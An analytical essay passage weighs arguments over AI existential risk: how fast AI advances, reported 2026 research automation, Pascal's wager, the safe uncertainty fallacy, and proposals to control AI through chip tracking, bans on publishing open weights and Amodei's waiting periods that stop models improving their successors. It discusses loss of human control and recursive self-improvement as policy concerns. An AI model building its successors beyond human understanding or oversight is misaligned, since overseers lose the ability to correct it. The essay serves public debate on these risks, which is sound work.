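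Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from deploying it and much less from developing it. That seems right for most harms, since a biased hiring tool hurts nobody until an employer uses it. Loss of control is different because a model that runs a laboratory's experiments, with access to the laboratory's code and computers, is already in use in the relevant sense.

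The second dispute is over how fast AI can advance. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because engineers had to keep each round of testing safe before expanding it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to gain most valuable knowledge slowly, as it did with driving. Testing a drug or an economic policy means experimenting on people, and societies won't allow unlimited experiments. They also doubt that more AI research means more progress, because researchers crowd around popular ideas, which led them to neglect neural networks for decades.

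The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It concludes that self-driving cars took so long because AI needs far more examples than people do, and sees no reason why that should stay true. This is only half convincing, because a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move, and greater intelligence would not make a five-year drug trial finish in a week. But these limits vary widely between tasks. A computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds, without putting patients or pedestrians at risk. Evans's deck includes a similar idea, that AI can automate "anything where verification is scalable".

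The two sides are closer on AI research than the titles of their work suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to increase gradually, with no single moment when AI begins to improve itself. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but replies that the face of Mount Everest is continuous too, and "you still wouldn't want to ski down it".

They also disagree about whether history can supply a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI risk has "no useful reference class". If that is true, it weakens Evans's reassuring precedents as much as anyone's estimate of doom. The AI Futures Project recalls an essay from 3 March 2020 in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two attitudes to the new coronavirus. One group extrapolated its growth, while the other thought very bad outcomes unlikely because the world seldom changes quickly. The second group was badly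 wrong, but the AI Futures Project admits that one could also cite the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, when nothing happened.

### The evidence of 2026

Events since that exchange have favored the people who expected fast progress, at least where computers can check the answers. In October 2026 AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model found the core of its version of the refutation with no human input (*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, October 2026). OpenAI's AI then solved what the researcher Sophie Huiberts called the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, November 2026). The public's shallow use of AI did not prevent these advances.

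These results make it hard to argue that LLMs only rearrange what people have already written. They are weaker evidence about work with no clear test of success, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. That is a large part of AI research, and when models designed tests for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful.

In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The company used ratings from its own models, so the exact number is somewhat doubtful.

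Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it would not by itself cause an explosion. If AI finished a share f of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1/(1 − f) times as fast. That is about 1.35 times for 26% and ten times for 90%, so most of the acceleration comes when people have little left to do. Both sides can therefore find support in the figure, because it is modest but has risen enormously in six months. The formula also ignores other bottlenecks, such as the supply of chips for experiments.

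Forecasts differ accordingly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project (November 2026) expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. Ege Erdil of Mechanize, one of the critics who called stories of doom unfalsifiable, thinks it will take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

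Even a fast forecast doesn't show that such systems will be hostile, and a later arrival would give people more time to learn how to control them. But even Erdil's date is hard to reconcile with Evans's base case. Evans told Farnam Street in 2025 that the industry would build on AI for the next 10 or 15 years, "and then there'll be something else". If Erdil is about right, full automation will arrive around when Evans expects the next platform.

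## The argument that little can be done about an unknown risk

Near the end of *Ways to think about AGI*, Evans turns from whether the danger is real to what anyone should do about it. He introduces the essay as about "a fundamentally unknown and unknowable risk" and later asks, "if you can't know, do you worry, or shrug?" He mentions Pascal's wager, compares AGI to meteorites, and argues that even people convinced of the danger couldn't stop the technology.

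The choice between worrying about a risk and shrugging at it depends on whether the risk is unknowable or just unknown. If nobody can ever learn anything about it, there may be little to do but shrug. If people don't understand it yet, they can study it, or slow down while they do.

### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that it makes sense to believe in God even without proof. Suppose that God exists with probability p, that believers then receive an infinite reward, and that believing has a finite cost c. The expected value of believing is

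p × ∞ − c = ∞

for any p above zero, so it doesn't matter how unlikely God is. A standard objection is that the same sum recommends every god who promises an infinite reward, including one who rewards only unbelievers.

Evans mentions the wager but doesn't work through the parallel with AI risk. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any chance of it seems to justify any sacrifice. But someone could use the same reasoning to argue that people must build AI whatever the sacrifice, in case it prevents some other extinction. If the case for taking AI risk seriously depended on this reasoning, it would be reasonable to dismiss it.

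But most people who make the case don't rely on a tiny probability or an infinite loss. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk at 5%. *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a 1% chance of developing technology within a decade that humanity might not survive is enough to make the case. Few people would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing, and their reason for refusing wouldn't depend on Pascal's wager.

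On the same forum, *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that people should dismiss long-range forecasts held with low confidence, and that the focus on extinction distracts from harms people can already see. But someone who dismisses a forecast still has to act, and carrying on as before makes sense only if the risk is low, which is also a forecast.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) calls this mistake the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to reason that nobody has any idea how a situation will turn out and "Therefore, it'll be fine." Alexander was replying to Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen had argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, that destruction is easier to picture than a future in which everything works together, and that existential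 risk from AI is only one distant possibility among many.

Alexander considers three stronger versions of Cowen's argument. One is that things almost never kill humanity, so only strong evidence should move anyone from a very low estimate. Alexander asks the reader to imagine astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but nobody would conclude that it was harmless. There is no track record for such ships or for AI that is smarter than people, and anyone who substitutes another record runs into the reference-class problem.

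Another version of the argument is that if AI could turn out in a hundred ways and extinction is one of them, the probability of extinction is perhaps 1%. But the possibilities needn't be equally likely. Alexander replies that the aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, and that thinking up more stories about them doesn't make the ship any safer.

The last version treats anything unproven as having no chance of being true. Alexander recalls doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, before anyone had studied the question.

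Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He also wrote that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, but his own objection about counting possibilities applies to this rule. Extinction gets one half if the options are extinction and survival, but one third if survival is divided into flourishing and stagnation, so ignorance alone doesn't determine a probability. A reader's comment under *Response to Tyler Cowen*, another reply to the same post, makes the more modest claim that radical uncertainty about safety should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic, which seems right.

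The fallacy applies to only part of what Evans says. He calls the risk real and never claims that AI is safe because nobody understands it. He bases his expectation that AI will "by default" become ordinary software on what happened to earlier waves of automation. This is the version of the argument based on past cases, so it has the weakness that Alexander found in that version. Evans closes by saying that he prefers this answer, which doesn't make it more likely.

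A shrug can be a sensible response even to a considerable danger, because a person who can do nothing about a threat gains little by worrying about it. Evans's conclusion therefore depends heavily on his claim that little can be done.

Prominent people who take the risk seriously don't seem to have answered the essay by name. Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes a long weekly review of AI news and often argues with skeptics, doesn't mention Evans in *AI #63* (2024), the first issue after the essay came out, or in the discussion of regulation and motives in the next issue, *AI #64* (2024). The replies that bear on this part of the essay address Cowen, the heads of AI companies or the general public.

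### Eight million expected lives

The usual way to decide about an uncertain danger is to multiply the probability by the loss. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives an example. Jacob Tsimerman had just received the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, when he announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. He then set up an institute for mathematicians who want to help. In explaining Tsimerman's case, Gowers writes that if mathematicians can lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. With a world population of about 8.3 billion, the sum is

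0.001 × 8.3 billion = 8.3 million

The 0.1% here has to mean a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 5% to 4.9%. Cutting a 5% risk by a thousandth would still save 415,000 lives in expectation. Unlike Pascal's wager, this calculation involves no infinite values, and it counts only people alive today.

But the 0.1% is an unmeasured assumption about how much a new institute could change the probability of something that has never happened. If the true reduction were a millionth of a percentage point, the same calculation would give 83 lives. The result is as much a guess as the probability, and multiplying by eight billion makes almost any guess look impressive. It may even be uncertain whether the institute would lower or raise the risk. Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic to make AI safer, and he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

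This objection makes the figure useless for ranking one project against another, but it doesn't show that the projects are worthless. Gowers doesn't think the calculation settles much either. He says he is far too uncertain to recommend any position on extinction, and that he joined the institute's advisory panel because he didn't know how worried to be. He had avoided the subject for years, partly because he feared what it might oblige him to do. He asks whether he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years and didn't make a big effort to reduce it. Tsimerman himself thinks an international treaty to slow AI would probably do far more good than mathematicians can.

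Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, gives a subtler reason to discount the risk. Many dangers sound as if they might have a 10% chance of ending humanity when people first hear of them. Garfinkel thinks a much clearer understanding would make people less worried about most of them. Climate scientists can rely on tested models and records of past temperatures, while people who study AI risk rely on loose analogies, ambiguous concepts and experiments on systems that may differ greatly from future ones. So AI may rank high among existential risks mainly because it is hard to analyze.

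Garfinkel doesn't conclude that people should stop worrying, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10% and expects that further study has a 90% chance of lowering that estimate to 1%. For 10% to be a consistent estimate now, the remaining outcome must raise it to 91%:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91% = 10%

The research will probably reassure this person, but they can't claim that reassurance before doing it. The calculation is a good argument for studying the risk, which people who worry about it or shrug it off don't necessarily do.

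### Looking for asteroids

Evans considers comparing AI to meteorites but rejects the comparison. Large meteorites have no benefits, whereas automation has mostly been good for people over the last 200 years. People also know that meteorites are real and could destroy humanity, yet, he writes, "we're not really looking for them."

This was wrong when he wrote it. In 1998 NASA set out, at Congress's request, to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer across, which are large enough that an impact could have global effects. NASA announced in 2011 that it had done so. None of the large ones it has found is on course to hit Earth in the next century. By late 2025, astronomers had found more than 40,000 near-Earth asteroids of all sizes.

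Evans's argument is stronger for smaller objects. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 meters across by 2020, and NASA has still found fewer than half of an estimated 25,000. One of these could devastate a region but not end humanity. NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find most of the rest. It will cost about $1.2 billion to develop, and NASA has committed to launching it by June 2028. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour, which showed that people can move such an object.

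The asteroid comparison gives little support to shrugging off the risk from AI. Governments paid to investigate a danger far less likely than 1% a century, and what they found was mostly reassuring. AI is a harder problem because nobody can predict a future model's behavior the way astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead. Slowing AI could also require people to give up something useful, which searching the sky does not. Amodei says he wants AI to speed up medical research partly because his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later.

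### Can anyone ban mathematics?

"Presume, though, you decide the doomers are right: what can you do?" Evans asks. He argues that the technology is in principle public and that open-source models are spreading. He grants that LLMs need many expensive chips for now, noting that Nvidia had sold $47.5 billion worth in twelve months and couldn't meet demand. But he expects that within a decade models will be more efficient and chips will be everywhere. "In the end, you can't ban mathematics," he writes. He asks readers to imagine how hard it would be to stop people from building nuclear bombs if anyone could make one in a garage from household materials.

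Nobody can stop people from knowing how LLMs work, but serious proposals for controlling AI are mostly about hardware. Training a leading model, like enriching uranium, takes an industrial plant that is difficult to hide. Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic, has summarized in his newsletter what researchers think it would take to stop AI progress. Governments would track chips from the factory, concentrate them in a small number of registered data centers, and inspect and monitor those centers. They would also watch for new chip factories and restrict the equipment such factories need. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips.

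These measures are intrusive and would need rival governments to cooperate, but unlike banning an idea, they are not impossible. The bottleneck has also become easier to see since 2024, as companies have spent heavily on data centers.

Evans's argument is stronger over a longer period. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. If a model needs 100,000 chips to train today and that trend continues, the same result will take about 550 chips in five years and three in ten years, too few for any inspector to find, even if the chips themselves don't improve. The trend may not last, and limits on computing power would slow it by leaving researchers fewer chips for experiments. Still, a limit on chips looks like a way to gain years rather than a permanent ban.

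Open-weight models are a more immediate problem. Their developers publish the numbers the models learned in training, so anyone can download, change and run the models, and nobody can recall them. In *AI #64*, Zvi agrees with the investor Vinod Khosla that publishing the weights of the most advanced models gives them to every country. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that Chinese researchers were quite capable of catching up on their own, and that open models might get around Chinese censorship. The previous issue describes Sophon, a Chinese method for making a model hard to retrain for particular purposes. Its main weakness, Clark pointed out, is that developers have to know in advance which misuse they want to prevent.

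A government could ban companies from publishing their most capable models, which would be much easier than confiscating copies afterwards. But it would have to act before publication, and other governments might not do the same.

Evans says of AGI that "on a scale of decades, it will happen anyway". He may be right, but this isn't a reason to relax. He acknowledges the difficulty, adding in a parenthesis that a doomer might say this explains why nobody has heard from aliens, because every civilization builds AGI and "it turns them into paperclips". If AGI is both inevitable and dangerous, it matters greatly whether it arrives before or after people learn to control it.

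### Buying time

In autumn 2026 the argument about delay moved from essays to proposed laws. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He wanted outside evaluators inside AI companies, joint action by industry and democratic governments to control the pace, and coordination with China on safety while limits on chip exports continued.

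The follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and that the right choices could make it very small. On this view, asking whether people should worry or shrug leaves out the choices that matter most. But he partly agrees with Evans about bans, calling a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want to lose the benefits of powerful AI or let authoritarian states build it first.

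Amodei proposes that the law require companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block training or release. His most novel proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The delay is meant to prevent a chain in which each model builds its successor without people understanding the process.

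Anthropic has taken some smaller steps itself. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company adopted a 14-day waiting period and delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimated how much these measures would slow AI progress. He assumed that the 60-to-90-day rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, which he called generous. By his median estimate, the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14 days, if the company kept to them throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week training delay would slow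 progress by only two or three days, since the company's other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates this effect. All the estimates are very uncertain, and they come from a group that expects AI to progress unusually fast.

Evans could reasonably take these numbers as support, because the most prominent proposal from inside the industry would delay things by months. Lifland instead concludes that the proposal doesn't go far enough. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, followed by an international agreement to slow down. If China were determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race. He also prefers limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research over rules that depend on judging whether each model is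 safe, because nobody is good at that yet.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time is enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so no domestic law could suffice. Amodei says little about international agreements in his second essay. If Lifland is right about the time needed, whether anything useful can be done depends mostly on whether the American and Chinese governments can reach a deal and check that both are keeping it. Evans doesn't discuss this question in his essay.

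### Who gains from a warning

Evans suspects some AI companies of wanting to shut out rivals. He paraphrases them as saying that AI is very dangerous and that they are building it as fast as they can, "but don't let anyone else do it". This is usually called regulatory capture, which means that an industry gets the rules it must obey written in its own favor. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). Amodei had noted in September that he had been accused of this before for supporting regulation.

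There are grounds for suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a possible market of $30 trillion. A large company can also afford mandatory tests more easily than a small one can. When Amodei announced the waiting period, Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading, so investors evidently didn't expect it to cost the company much. Karpf nevertheless thinks that an unregulated race is the worst arrangement, and that the companies shouldn't set its pace.

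In the month Evans published his essay, technology companies and investors were spending tens of millions of dollars to block strict safety rules in Washington, according to a Politico report quoted in *AI #64*. IBM and Meta led the effort, and Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz, Evans's former employer, took part. A week earlier, Zvi had complained that Anthropic would support only the lightest regulation. Companies that sell chips or give away models have as much to lose from strict rules as a leading laboratory has to gain from them. Anyone who discounts the warnings because of financial interest therefore has the same reason to discount much of the reassurance.

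The theory of self-interest is least convincing for people who lost money by speaking up or leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 and gave up shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, apparently to avoid signing a promise not to criticize the company. *AI #64* reports that Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned that May. Leike said a few days later that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development.

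Signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a fortune, and many of these employees own shares in the companies they want to slow down. People who were already worried about AI may also be more likely to take jobs in AI safety. Kokotajlo's sacrifice is good evidence that he believed what he said, but not that he was right. Evans had already granted that much of the alarm is sincere, so his doubts about companies' motives barely strengthen or weaken his argument.
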